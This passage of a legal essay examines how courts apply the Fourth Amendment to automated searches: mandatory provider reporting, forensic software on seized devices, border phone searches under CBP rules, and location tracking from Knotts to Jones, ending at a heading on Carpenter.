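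The Wisconsin Supreme Court backed away from the question in Gasper's case, throwing out the court of appeals' reasoning, which had relied on Snapchat's terms. Schaerr and colleagues point out that Gasper would have had to click an extra button and read a 16-page agreement to find the warning about reports to NCMEC. They also argue that the government cannot require companies to report and then use the companies' notices to show that users expected no privacy.

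Blocker petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court on October 2, 2026 (No. 26-460). His lawyers, Fidell and colleagues, rely on *Chatrie*, the June 2026 geofence decision, which held that people do not give up privacy in their data "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." The Seventh Circuit had ruled in Blocker's case in May, while *Chatrie* was pending, and Easterbrook had written that *Chatrie* might affect the question of consent.

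Blocker's lawyers ask the justices, at a minimum, to send the case back for the Seventh Circuit to reconsider. Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026) reports that the justices did the same with two geofence rulings the day after *Chatrie*. No order on Blocker's petition had been reported by early December 2026.

### Reporting crimes that depend on context

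Some members of Congress want to extend mandatory reporting to drug sales. In March 2023 Senators Roger Marshall and Jeanne Shaheen introduced the Cooper Davis Act, which would have required companies to report directly to the DEA any sales of fentanyl, methamphetamine and counterfeit drugs on their services. As Park recounts, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in July 2023, but it expired in January 2025 without a full Senate vote.

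The bill would have left companies free not to search, as the law on abuse material does, but it would have barred them from deliberately blinding themselves to readily apparent violations. Park argues that this would push companies towards large-scale automated searching. Under the present law, a company can avoid most of its reporting duty by not looking, and the clause would have made that riskier. Defendants could then argue more convincingly that the government had caused the scanning. Park still thinks courts would probably treat the companies as private.

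Drug messages are also much harder to identify than known images. No list of forbidden messages exists for software to match, so a program would have to infer a sale from the words and their context. The same words might come from a dealer, a patient, a worried parent or someone making a joke. If a program wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, a service carrying a billion messages a day would flag about 100,000 harmless ones daily. The error rates that courts quote for hash matching would not apply to such a program.

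Park therefore favors the warrant requirement of the Second and Ninth Circuits. A hash match may supply probable cause for the warrant, but a program's guess about a conversation might not, especially if the company could not say how often the program was wrong. The DEA could then receive large numbers of reports that it could not lawfully read. The bill would at least have required each company to state whether a person or a program had found the evidence, so agents would have known which reports were affected.

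## Software that searches a seized computer or phone

When police run software on a seized device, the search is clearly a government search rather than a private one. Police usually have a warrant, so the dispute is about how far it reaches, because the software can read every file on the device and the warrant covers only some of them.

### Why a phone needs a warrant

Police who arrest someone may search the person's pockets without a warrant, to protect themselves and to stop the suspect from destroying evidence. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to extend that power to the data on a phone. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that data cannot injure an officer, and that police who hold the phone can usually preserve the data while they apply for a warrant. Police may still search a phone without a warrant in an emergency.

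Roberts also relied on the quantity of data. A typical phone then held 16 gigabytes, enough for millions of pages of text, and he thought searching one would usually expose more than the most thorough search of a house. The next question is what the warrant must contain, which Granick (2026) considers just as important in *Making Warrants Great Again*, a paper that sets out the arguments of the American Civil Liberties Union.

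### Copying everything and searching the copy

Investigators usually take a device away, make an exact copy of its contents, and work on the copy to avoid altering the original. Forensic software then recovers deleted files, indexes the text and lets an officer sort everything by date, type or keyword.

Under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41(e)(2)(B), a judge may authorize agents to seize a device or copy its data. Unless the warrant says otherwise, they may review the data later, as long as the review is consistent with the warrant. The deadline for carrying out the warrant applies only to the seizing or copying.

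If officers couldn't copy a device and search it elsewhere, they would have to stay in someone's home for weeks. But copying the whole device gives them far more than they have probable cause to see. Officers looking for a stolen piano can't search a desk drawer, because a piano wouldn't fit inside. Size doesn't limit the search of a hard drive in this way. A photograph can be hidden inside a spreadsheet or under a false name, so officers can always say that they need to open everything.

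That claim also creates a problem for the plain view rule. Officers who are searching lawfully may seize obviously incriminating items they come across, even if their warrant does not mention them. If they may open every file, everything on the device comes into plain view, and a warrant for one kind of evidence works like a general warrant.

### The baseball drug tests

In 2002 the baseball players' union agreed to anonymous drug tests, meant only to show whether more than 5 percent of players tested positive. A company called Comprehensive Drug Testing kept the names and results. Federal agents investigating a suspected steroid supplier learned that ten players had tested positive and got a warrant for those players' records. The magistrate let the agents take computer data away on condition that computer specialists, not the investigators, sort it first.

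In April 2004 the agents copied a directory of thousands of files that covered hundreds of other players, 13 other sports organizations and a business unrelated to sport. Staff had offered to hand over the ten players' results, but the agents rejected the offer. The lead investigator searched the copy himself and used what he saw to get more warrants. The government later argued that the other players' results had been in plain view.

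The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument as "too clever by half" in *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc.* (2010). The court reasoned that accepting it would give agents every reason to take the whole hard drive, and the computer in the next room too. It upheld orders requiring the government to return the data on everyone except the ten. By then, newspapers had already named several stars said to have tested positive.

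Judge Carlos Bea noted that the test results were off the edge of the investigator's screen, so he had to scroll right to see them. The investigator could have first copied the ten players' rows into a blank spreadsheet and seen only those.

Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wanted rules for future cases. When the court first decided the case in 2009, a majority made his rules binding. After the Justice Department asked for reconsideration, he lost that majority, according to Ohm (2011), in *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges*. In 2010 the rules reappeared as guidance in a separate opinion that four other judges joined:

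- The government should give up any reliance on plain view in digital searches.
- Specialists or an independent third party should separate the data, and government specialists should tell investigators only about what the warrant covers.
- Applications should state the actual risk that someone will destroy the data, and any earlier attempts to get it.
- The search method should aim only at information for which there is probable cause, and investigators should see only that.
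- The government should return or destroy the rest, and keep the magistrate informed.

Judge Consuelo Callahan objected that Kozinski cited no authority for much of this. She also pointed out that Rule 41, as amended in 2009, lets officers keep a copy of the data they seize. Orin Kerr had already criticized the lack of authority in the court's 2009 opinion in *Ninth Circuit Enacts Miranda-Like Code for Computer Search and Seizure*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In *How the Ninth Circuit Tried To End Plain View for Computer Searches*, he argued that the court had in effect abolished plain view for computers without admitting it.

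### Filters that look for something else

Matthew Mann, who trained lifeguards in Indiana, hid a video camera in a women's locker room and accidentally filmed himself installing it. In 2007 police got a warrant to search his computers for images of women in locker rooms and other private places. Detective Paul Huff used Forensic Tool Kit, a program that indexes everything on a drive and flags files that match a library of known files, mostly child abuse images. It flagged four files on an external drive. Huff opened them along with many others and found a large collection of child pornography as well as two locker-room videos.

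The Seventh Circuit, in *USA v. Matthew Mann* (2010), accepted Huff's use of the program because the images he was looking for could have been anywhere on the drives. But once the program had flagged the four files, he knew or should have known that they were outside the warrant, because they matched a library of known images and the warrant was for pictures that Mann had presumably taken himself. Opening them was therefore unlawful. The prosecution lost only those four files, and Mann's 63-month sentence stood. The judges were troubled that Huff had not stopped to get a second warrant when he first found abuse images, since the police had the drives and nothing was urgent. They declined to adopt the Ninth Circuit's 2009 rules.

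Two years later, the use of the same filter determined the outcome of a case. In 2010 agents searching a house for evidence of passport fraud seized about 130 devices, including a laptop and a storage drive that belonged to Christopher Schlingloff, who lived there but was not a target of the investigation. The analyst, Scott McNamee, switched on the filter for abuse images, as he had in all of his 30 or so cases, although his agency rarely dealt with such images. The program flagged two videos. He opened them briefly to confirm what they were, then stopped and reported them. A second warrant led to 33 videos.

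In *United States v. Schlingloff* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois first admitted the evidence, partly because Judge James Shadid believed the filter could not be turned off separately. The defense then showed him that a checkbox controlled it. He reversed himself and suppressed the files, reasoning that an analyst who sets up software to find a certain kind of file cannot claim to have come across it by accident. McNamee, the analyst, conceded that his office lacked the staff for full manual searches, so he would not have found the videos by hand either.

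Shadid relied partly on an old requirement that plain-view discoveries be accidental, which the Supreme Court had dropped in *Horton v. California* (1990). *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) gives his result firmer support. Police who were lawfully in an apartment after a shooting moved some stereo equipment to read its serial numbers, and learned that it was stolen. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment was a separate search because it was unrelated to the shooting. Checking every file on a laptop against a list of illegal images during a passport investigation is much the same. The government could reply that the program had to read every file anyway, and that the comparison exposed nothing new except a match.

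### Tests that reveal only contraband

That reply draws on a series of Supreme Court decisions about binary searches, which can reveal only whether something illegal is present. In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents had a trained dog sniff a traveler's luggage at a New York airport. The Court excluded the cocaine as evidence because the agents had held the bags for 90 minutes, but it reasoned that the sniff itself was not a search. The sniff revealed only whether the bags held narcotics, and no one had to open them or see the lawful things inside. For the same reason, the Court found that the chemical test in *Jacobsen* was not a search.

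*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) extended the rule to a dog that police walked around a car during a stop for speeding. The majority reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband. It distinguished the thermal imager in *Kyllo*, which could reveal lawful activity in a home. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the infallible dog is a legal fiction, and that a false alert leads police to open a bag or trunk full of lawful things.

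The rule does not extend to the front porch of a home. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug dog onto the porch of a house, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on property law. Visitors may walk up and knock, but a homeowner does not invite them to bring a dog and look for evidence. Three of the five justices in the majority would also have found an invasion of privacy.

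In 2008, a federal judge in Pennsylvania had to decide whether police search a drive when they hash its files. After Robert Crist fell behind on his rent, the men his landlord hired to clear the house put his computer on the curb. A man who took it home found videos of child abuse and called the police. Without a warrant, a state agent copied the drive, hashed every file, and compared the results with the hashes of known and suspected abuse images. He found five known videos and 171 suspected ones. He then opened a gallery of every picture on the drive and found almost 1,600 images that he believed or suspected were child pornography.

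In *United States v. Crist*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that hashing a drive was a search because it made every file, picture and browsing record available for review. The government had argued that the agents did not look at any files when they ran the hashes. Chief Judge Yvette Kane excluded the evidence. She refused to apply the good-faith exception because the police had relied on their own judgment rather than a magistrate's.

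*Crist* is weaker authority on hashing than it first appears. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Holds that Running Hash Values on Computer Is A Search*, Kerr found it unclear which step Kane considered the search. He thought this mattered little because opening the gallery was undoubtedly a search. Kane's reason for finding a search also fits the indexing program, which can display everything, better than it fits the hash comparison, which returned only matches.

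### Whether a perfect scanner would be a search

Suppose the government had a program that checked every computer in the country, never made a mistake, and reported only the machines that held a known illegal image. By the reasoning in *Caballes*, police could run it on everyone without a warrant or any suspicion, because it would expose nothing that anyone had a legitimate interest in hiding.

Property law would block much of this. To check a computer in someone's home, the government would have to run code on it. That resembles the intrusions in *Jones*, the GPS tracker case, and *Jardines*, the drug-sniffing dog case, and courts would have trouble explaining why a program inside the house is different. The program's accuracy would not matter, just as the dog's accuracy did not matter to Scalia.

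The property argument is much weaker for a computer that the police already hold lawfully, or for files on a company's server. In those cases the Fourth Amendment might well not cover the scan, unless courts decide that reading by a machine is itself a search or that copying the data is a seizure. Granick notes that the law on copying is unsettled.

Even so, the *Caballes* rule would cover only a small part of what police look for, because few files are illegal to possess. A spreadsheet of drug sales or a threatening message is evidence of a crime but not contraband, and a program that reported it would reveal private information. Whoever controls the list also decides what the program finds. Retraining a drug dog to detect political pamphlets would be difficult, but an official could add a pamphlet's hash to the list in seconds, and the scanner would then flag copies of it as accurately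 as it flags contraband.

Kozinski's guidance would have barred investigators from running hashing tools that identify known illegal files unless the warrant specifically authorized it and there was probable cause to believe such files were on the device. The Seventh Circuit was skeptical of requiring a magistrate to approve search tools in every case.

### Searching the copy for a second crime

Once police have a copy, they can return to it for other investigations. In August 2016, police in Oakland County, Michigan, seized Kristopher Hughes's phone under a warrant for evidence of drug dealing. Detective Edward Wagrowski extracted the phone's contents with Cellebrite, a forensic program. The resulting 600-page report covered more than 2,000 calls, 2,900 text messages and 1,000 photographs.

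About a month later, the prosecutor in a separate armed robbery case against Hughes asked Wagrowski to search the data again. Wagrowski searched for the phone numbers of the victim and Lisa Weber, a woman who had been at the house, and for words such as "killer," Hughes's nickname. He found 19 calls between Hughes and Weber on the night of the robbery, and texts telling Hughes where the house was and that it was unlocked. Two juries could not agree on a verdict. A third convicted Hughes after the prosecutor argued that the calls and texts supported Weber's disputed testimony. Hughes was sentenced to 25 to 60 years.

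The Michigan Supreme Court, in *People v Hughes* (2020), unanimously held that the second search violated the Fourth Amendment. The prosecutor had cited *Jacobsen* to argue that Hughes lost his privacy interest in the data once police had lawfully searched it. The court disagreed because a warrant lets police look only as far as its terms allow, so a lawful search for drug evidence did not allow them to search the rest of the phone.

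The prosecutor also argued that evidence of drug dealing might have been anywhere in the report. But Cellebrite could find drug-related words and contacts without anyone reading the rest, and nothing suggested that Hughes had hidden his files. On this reasoning, the better software is at finding particular evidence, the harder it is for police to justify reading everything.

Under *Hughes*, a search must be "reasonably directed" at the crime in the warrant. The court listed nine considerations, including the kind of data likely to hold evidence, the tools available for sorting it, and any signs of concealment. If Wagrowski had come across the robbery messages while looking for drug evidence, the prosecutor could probably have used them under the plain view rule. Justice David Viviano would also have made the officer's purpose a factor that could decide the outcome. The justices sent the case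 back for a lower court to decide whether his trial lawyer's failure to raise the Fourth Amendment entitled Hughes to relief.

The same problem arose in *People v. Carson*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided on August 1, 2025. Carson had taken money and belongings from his neighbor, and prosecutors used text messages from his phone as evidence. The court held that the phone warrant was not specific enough. According to Komorn Law's *MSC has ruled against extensive warrantless searches of cell phones*, a warrant must specify what police are looking for and cannot allow a search of "any and all data." But the court held that Carson's lawyer was not ineffective for failing to object. Chief Justice Megan Cavanagh noted that *Hughes* was decided more than six months too late to guide the lawyer.

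Investigators can also search seized data again outside the original case. Granick reports that the FBI appears to have loaded unfiltered results from an email warrant into a central database. FBI staff then searched them hundreds of times in ways the warrant had not authorized, including for other investigations.

### Limits set before the search or after it

Kerr opposes protocols like Kozinski's. In a 2010 article, he argued that a magistrate who dictates how agents must search a computer exceeds a magistrate's powers. He relied partly on *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), where the Supreme Court wrote that a warrant has to describe with particularity only the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized. In practice, he argued, the magistrate hears only from the government, before anyone knows what is on the device, and will often guess wrong. Later hearings then focus on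 whether agents followed the magistrate's conditions, so judges never work out what a reasonable computer search looks like. Kerr would have judges decide that after the search, when both sides can argue about what the agents did.

Ohm replied that the conditions serve probable cause and particularity, which magistrates already enforce in advance. A magistrate would refuse a warrant for two houses if the evidence concerned only one. Courts once let police seize whole filing cabinets and sort the papers later, but Ohm regarded that as a compromise made for paper records. Typical hard drives had grown from about 80 gigabytes in 2005 to a terabyte by 2011. He argued that if judges could not attach conditions, they might logically have to refuse computer warrants altogether.

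Some courts have taken a middle position. In 2012 the Vermont Supreme Court struck down a magistrate's condition that police give up reliance on the plain view doctrine, but upheld a requirement that people outside the investigation sort the data. The *Hughes* court noted the dispute without settling it, and included the type and breadth of the search protocol among its nine considerations.

The baseball case supports Ohm on one point. The magistrate's written conditions did not stop the investigator, but they made it easy for judges to see that he had ignored them. Hughes had no such protection and won his ruling more than four years after the search. Kerr is more persuasive about detailed methods, such as a list of approved keywords, because investigators often learn what to look for only as they search. A rule about which crime they may investigate is much easier to write in advance.

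Either approach needs a record of what the police did. Granick says officers generally don't keep search logs unless required to, and she would require logs whether a judge reviews the method before or after the search. In Hughes's case, the record did not show to what extent police had searched the phone for drug evidence.

Machine learning makes such records more important, because it returns probable matches instead of exact ones. The maker of the forensic tool BlackLight advertised in 2019 that the tool could sort pictures and videos into categories such as drugs, weapons, currency, gambling and swimwear. An officer with a drug warrant could open only the pictures rated as showing drugs, or tick every category, as McNamee ticked the box for abuse images. Granick asks whether a match that the software rates as 20 percent certain gives police probable cause to open the file.

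The answer depends partly on how often the program is wrong. Suppose a phone holds 1,000 photographs, ten of which show drugs, and the program finds nine of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The officer would open about 59 photographs, about 50 of them irrelevant. That exposes far less than scrolling through all 1,000, but a lower threshold for flagging photographs could return hundreds. A judge reviewing the search would need to know which threshold the officer chose.

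## Searches of phones and laptops at the border

Police who arrest someone inside the United States generally need a warrant to search the person's phone. A customs officer at an airport can search the phone without one, and usually needs no reason to suspect its owner. The border exception, which allows this, developed through searches of ships, trunks and mail. Courts and officials adapted it to phones mainly by distinguishing searches in which an officer scrolls through a device from those in which a machine copies or analyzes it.

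### A rule made for luggage

The border exception covers people and property entering or leaving the country, including at international airports. In *United States v. Jose Belmonte Cardozo* (2026), Judge Marvin Quattlebaum traced the exception to 1789, when the Congress that proposed the Fourth Amendment also passed a customs law letting officials board ships they suspected of hiding goods. Courts justify it by citing the government's interest in collecting duties, keeping out unwanted people and stopping contraband. They also reason that travelers expect less privacy at a border.

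Most border searches count as routine and require no suspicion. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Supreme Court let officers take apart a car's fuel tank without suspicion. Highly intrusive searches are nonroutine and usually require reasonable suspicion, which means a specific, objective basis for suspecting a particular person. This is a lower standard than probable cause. The Supreme Court applied it in *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985) to the detention of a traveler whom officers suspected of smuggling drugs inside her body. The Court has never found a search of property intrusive enough to be nonroutine.

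*United States v. Ramsey* (1977) comes closest to addressing phone searches. The Supreme Court allowed customs officers to open international mail to check for contraband. Regulations barred the officers from reading the letters without a warrant, and the Court left open whether the Constitution would also have stopped them. The data on a phone consists almost entirely of letters, photographs and other records.

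### Scrolling and copying

When Howard Cotterman drove into Arizona from Mexico in 2007, a government database alerted officers to his old convictions for child molestation. They looked through his laptop by hand and found nothing illegal, but some files were password-protected. Agents took the laptop to Tucson, about 170 miles away, where a forensic examiner recovered deleted abuse images. In *United States v. Cotterman* (2013), a larger than usual panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the forensic examination required reasonable suspicion. The judges compared such an examination to reading a diary line by line, along with everything the writer had erased. They found that the agents had reasonable suspicion, so prosecutors could use the images.

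The Fourth Circuit followed in *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018). Officers at Dulles airport found that a Turkish man flying home had firearm parts in his bags and no license to export them. They scrolled through his recent calls and messages, then sent his iPhone to a facility four miles away. The forensic search took a month and produced an 896-page report that included his emails, browsing history and precise past locations. The court held that such a search needs some suspicion of the individual but did not decide how much. It admitted the evidence because the officers had relied in good faith on earlier decisions.

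In *United States v. Touset* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the distinction. It required no suspicion for a search of property at the border, however thorough, because the Supreme Court had never required any.

Courts have also disagreed about what officers may look for. After finding cocaine in Miguel Cano's truck, border officials wrote down numbers from his phone's call log, photographed messages, and ran Cellebrite, the extraction program that police also used in *Hughes*. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Cano* (2019) that border officials may search a phone without a warrant only for contraband on the phone itself, such as child sexual abuse images. Evidence about the cocaine did not qualify, and the court vacated Cano's conviction. In *Alasaad v. Mayorkas* (2021), a civil suit by eleven travelers, the First Circuit disagreed and let officers look for evidence that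 someone had violated any law the border agencies enforce.

| Case | Court | Suspicion needed for a forensic search | What officers may look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cotterman* (2013) | Ninth Circuit | Reasonable suspicion | Later limited by *Cano* |
| *Kolsuz* (2018) | Fourth Circuit | Some, at a level left open | Evidence linked to the purposes of the border exception, under a 2019 ruling |
| *Touset* (2018) | Eleventh Circuit | None | No limit set |
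| *Cano* (2019) | Ninth Circuit | Reasonable suspicion | Digital contraband only |
| *Alasaad* (2021) | First Circuit | No warrant or probable cause; the agency's own policy generally required reasonable suspicion | Contraband and evidence of crimes the border agencies enforce |

A traveler landing in Miami has less constitutional protection against phone and laptop searches than one landing in Los Angeles, though no federal appeals court has required suspicion for a search by hand.

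### Two New York rulings and what followed

Two trial judges in New York went further than any appeals court in requiring warrants. In *United States v. Smith* (2023), agents copied Jatiek Smith's phone at Newark airport and applied for a warrant only weeks later. Judge Jed Rakoff held that, except in an emergency, officials need a warrant to copy and search an American citizen's phone at the border. In *United States v. Sultanov* (2024), an officer at John F. Kennedy airport asked Sultanov for his passcode, scrolled through his phone and found what he believed were child abuse images. Judge Nina Morrison extended the warrant requirement to such searches by hand.

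Neither defendant got the evidence excluded. Rakoff applied the good-faith exception, and Morrison applied it to a later forensic search for which agents had obtained a warrant.

The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind both judges' courts, took the opposite view in *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026). Officers stopped Chinwendu Alisigwe at the same airport in 2019 and 2021. Each time, an officer scrolled through his phone and photographed what he found, including other people's names, birthdates and social security numbers. The trial judge required reasonable suspicion but still admitted the photographs, and a jury convicted Alisigwe of bank fraud. In September, the appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Steven Menashi, that officers needed no suspicion. Laperruque (2026), in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*, criticized the decision for keeping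 a standard that suits a suitcase but not a phone.

According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*, Judge Eunice Lee voted to uphold the conviction but disagreed with the majority's "broad conclusion" that such searches are routine.

Other courts had ruled on border searches in July, soon after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's geofence decision. The Seventh Circuit again allowed searches by hand without suspicion (Sati and Peck, 2026, *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant*), and the Fourth Circuit agreed in *Belmonte Cardozo*. But according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules border phone searches of Palestinian American violated Fourth* (2026), federal judge Michael Nachmanoff held after a trial in Virginia that the government violated the Fourth Amendment in 2024 when it forensically searched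 the phones of Osama Abu Irshaid, who heads American Muslims for Palestine. He did not find that officers had retaliated against Irshaid for his speech. Virginia is in the Fourth Circuit, where *Kolsuz* requires suspicion for a forensic search.

*Chatrie* has had little effect on these cases so far because it concerned whether police had searched at all. Nobody disputes that looking through a phone at the border is a search, so these cases are about whether officers may do it without a warrant. *Chatrie* can help travelers only indirectly, by leading courts to give more weight to privacy in phone data.

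George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer in Texas and a naturalized citizen, is asking the Supreme Court to give it that weight. Border agents copied his phone in October 2016 when he returned from a weekend in Toronto, and they have searched it at least four more times. The government still has the copy, which includes confidential messages with clients it was trying to deport. He now leaves his work phone at home when he travels. The Fifth Circuit ruled against him in November 2025 because its earlier decisions had settled the question.

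In June 2026, days before *Chatrie* was decided, Anibowei's lawyers cited the case in asking for more time to seek review. Anibowei's petition (2026), filed on August 14, argues that a traveler's privacy claim is stronger than the one in *Chatrie*, because much of the data on a phone has never gone to any company. It also argues that the reasons for the border exception do not fit data, because customs duties apply to goods, and someone smuggling illegal files can store them online, cross with an empty phone and download them later.

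Quattlebaum answered a similar argument by saying that the government may still stop contraband that arrives on a phone, even if more of it arrives by other routes. That reasoning justifies some searches, but it supports *Cano*'s limit better than a general power to read a traveler's messages. The Supreme Court declined to review *Cano* in 2021, although the government had told the justices that the lower courts were divided. No order on Anibowei's petition had been reported by early December 2026.

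### The agency's definition and its counts

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) makes a similar distinction between basic and advanced searches. Its *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2018) defined an advanced search as one in which an officer connects external equipment to a device "to review, copy, and/or analyze its contents," not merely to gain access to it. Any other search was basic and needed no suspicion. An advanced search required a senior supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion or a national security concern.

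A replacement with the same title took effect on January 1, 2026. CBP (2026) dropped the word "review" from the definition of an advanced search and listed uses of equipment that do not make a search advanced, including bypassing a password, overcoming encryption and translating what is on the device. An officer may also copy the whole device without making the search advanced, if the only purpose is to separate out privileged material such as a lawyer's messages. The rules also require officers to disconnect the device from networks so that they see only what it stores.

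Under its directive, CBP must delete copies within 21 days of the end of a search unless it has grounds to keep them, such as probable cause. Even without probable cause, it may keep information relating to immigration, customs and "other enforcement matters." It may share what it keeps with other police agencies, including foreign ones. The directive creates no rights for travelers, so a traveler could not rely on it in court to challenge an advanced search in the Eleventh Circuit, which has held that the Constitution requires no suspicion for such searches.

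CBP searched 55,318 devices in the year to September 2025, up from 5,085 in the year to September 2012. Of the 2025 searches, 50,922 were basic and 4,396 were advanced. Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices* puts the number of travelers in the 2025 period at over 419 million, so officers searched roughly one device for every 7,600 travelers.

The number of searches is still rising. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high* cites figures obtained by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which show that officers carried out 47,517 basic searches and 4,564 advanced ones from October 2025 to June 2026. The total was 32 percent higher than in the same months a year earlier, and officers carried out more advanced searches in those nine months than in the whole of the previous year.

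In a 2025 listing, CBP also asked technology companies about tools for analyzing data from seized devices. WIRED reported that the listing described software able to find a "hidden language" in text messages, spot an object such as a red tricycle across different videos, and "find patterns" in large data sets. The listing was an inquiry, not a purchase. Running such a tool on data copied from a phone would normally be an advanced search under CBP's definition, because an officer would have to connect equipment to the phone to copy the data.

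### When the phone does the searching

Belmonte Cardozo arrived at Dulles from Bolivia in May 2024, and Officer Sara Oliphant asked him to unlock two iPhones. She opened the photo galleries, switched to the hidden folders and found abuse images after about two minutes. He pleaded guilty, kept his right to appeal, and received 18 years in prison.

Quattlebaum gave four reasons for treating Oliphant's search differently from the one in *Kolsuz*. "A person does the looking in a manual search, not a machine," he wrote. A manual search also ends when the officer runs out of time, patience or attention. It covers only what the phone's user could see, but forensic tools can recover deleted files and records the owner never knew about. Finally, it depends on the officer's memory and notes, while a forensic search produces a copy that the government may be able to keep and search again.

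Belmonte Cardozo argued that the iPhone's features make a manual search nearly as intrusive as a forensic one. A user can type a word and see the stored pictures that match it, or search for pictures of a particular person. An officer can do this without connecting anything to the phone, but the software still searches the whole photo library. Quattlebaum described the argument but did not answer it directly, perhaps because Oliphant had found the images just by opening folders.

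Another Fourth Circuit case raises the issue more directly. NACDL's *United States v. Michael Inofuentes* (2026) summarizes a brief that civil liberties groups and defense lawyers filed in June. According to the brief, agents conducted a long manual search, using keywords to search Inofuentes's WhatsApp messages, which included medical records and conversations with lawyers.

An AI assistant that runs on the phone would go much further than a keyword search. An officer reading one message every three seconds would need nearly 42 hours to get through 50,000 messages. An assistant could check all of them for references to undeclared cash, or to a political protest, and show the officer only the matches. The search would apparently still be basic under CBP's definition, which allows "review or analysis" of information on the device and depends on whether an officer connects equipment to it.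 The requirement to disconnect from networks would rule out assistants that run on a company's servers, but not those that work offline.

Two of Quattlebaum's reasons would no longer apply, because software would do the looking and the officer's patience would not limit how much it covered. He did warn that a manual search could become unreasonable if it took so long that officers kept the phone for an extended period, but software would make that less likely by shortening the search.

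His other two reasons would still hold, at least in part, because an ordinary assistant would not recover deleted files or give the government a full copy of the phone. Those differences matter, since the government has kept Anibowei's data for a decade. The distinction could therefore remain as a rule about copying and recovering data, but it would not limit what an officer can learn from data the phone already displays.

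The distinction also works badly when the automated search is the less revealing one. A hash-matching program would reveal far less than an officer scrolling through the phone's gallery. But if an officer had to connect equipment to run the program, CBP would treat it as an advanced search and require reasonable suspicion. Scrolling would require none, so an officer without suspicion could use only the more revealing method.

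Limits on what officers may look for would be less sensitive to changes in technology. Under *Cano*, an officer could not search for messages about a protest, whether by hand or with an AI assistant. Such limits are hard to enforce, because an officer scrolling for contraband will see other things anyway, and a traveler may never learn what anyone searched for. CBP requires officers to document each search, but travelers may struggle to get the records. The Independent Institute's *No Warrant, No Explanation* (2026), an opinion article, criticizes the agency for trying to keep secret what it did with phones and laptops it seized from a Virginia family at Dulles in October. To enforce *Cano* when an officer uses software, courts would need to see what the officer asked it to find.

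Cope and Castillo (2026), in *The Fourth Circuit Says Border Agents Can Search Your Phone By Hand*, argue that the same standard should apply whether an officer searches by hand or with software. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Belmonte Cardozo. Anibowei's lawyers would require a warrant for both kinds of search, and suggest that agents hold the phone while they apply for one.

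At the 2025 rate, requiring a warrant for every search would mean about 150 applications a day nationwide. Requiring one only for advanced searches would mean about 12, which looks manageable. The harder objection to a warrant requirement is that it would end most basic searches, because officers conducting them often have no particular suspicion. Requiring reasonable suspicion for any search in which software selects the results would be a smaller change, and it would follow from *Kolsuz*, which rested largely on how much personal information the forensic tool had extracted.

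Anyone defending such a rule would still have to answer Kerr's proposal that a search covers only what a person sees. Under that proposal, an officer who reads a dozen messages picked out by an assistant has searched less than one who scrolls through 40. But the assistant would have chosen the dozen from all 50,000 messages, and the officer could have asked it to do so without any reason to suspect the traveler.

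## Months of phone location records, and the cameras that came after

An officer who scrolls through a traveler's phone is plainly searching it, but it is less clear that watching a car on a public road, where anyone can see it, is a search. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that following a car using a radio signal was not a search. The Court took a different view once technology let police track a person for weeks at almost no cost, and lower courts are now deciding whether that later reasoning covers cameras.

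### From a beeper to a GPS tracker

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform that he then bought. They followed the drum by car towards Wisconsin, lost it when the driver took evasive action, and picked up the signal from a helicopter about an hour later. It led them to a cabin where they found a drug laboratory. The justices unanimously held that following the beeper was not a search, because anyone could have seen where the car was going on public roads and the beeper only made the police more efficient.

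The defendant warned that this reasoning would allow the police to watch any citizen 24 hours a day. The Court replied that if "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, different constitutional principles might apply. A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), it held that the police conducted a search when they monitored a beeper inside a private home.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents tracked Antoine Jones's Jeep by GPS for 28 days. They had a warrant for the tracker but installed it a day late and outside the area the warrant covered. The majority held that this was a search because the agents had physically intruded on the car. In two separate opinions, five justices thought that tracking someone for so long invaded privacy even if no one had touched the car.

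Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of the five, reasoned that the police would once hardly ever have watched a car constantly for four weeks, because it would have been too expensive, requiring a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Even four agents on duty at a time would have worked 2,688 hours. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was recording their every trip, although no law prevented it. Alito thought that shorter tracking was acceptable and that four weeks was clearly too long, but he did not say what the limit was. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was also concerned about short periods, since a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer.

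Prosecutors could not use the GPS data at Jones's next trial, so they used location records from his phone. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

### The phone records in *Carpenter*

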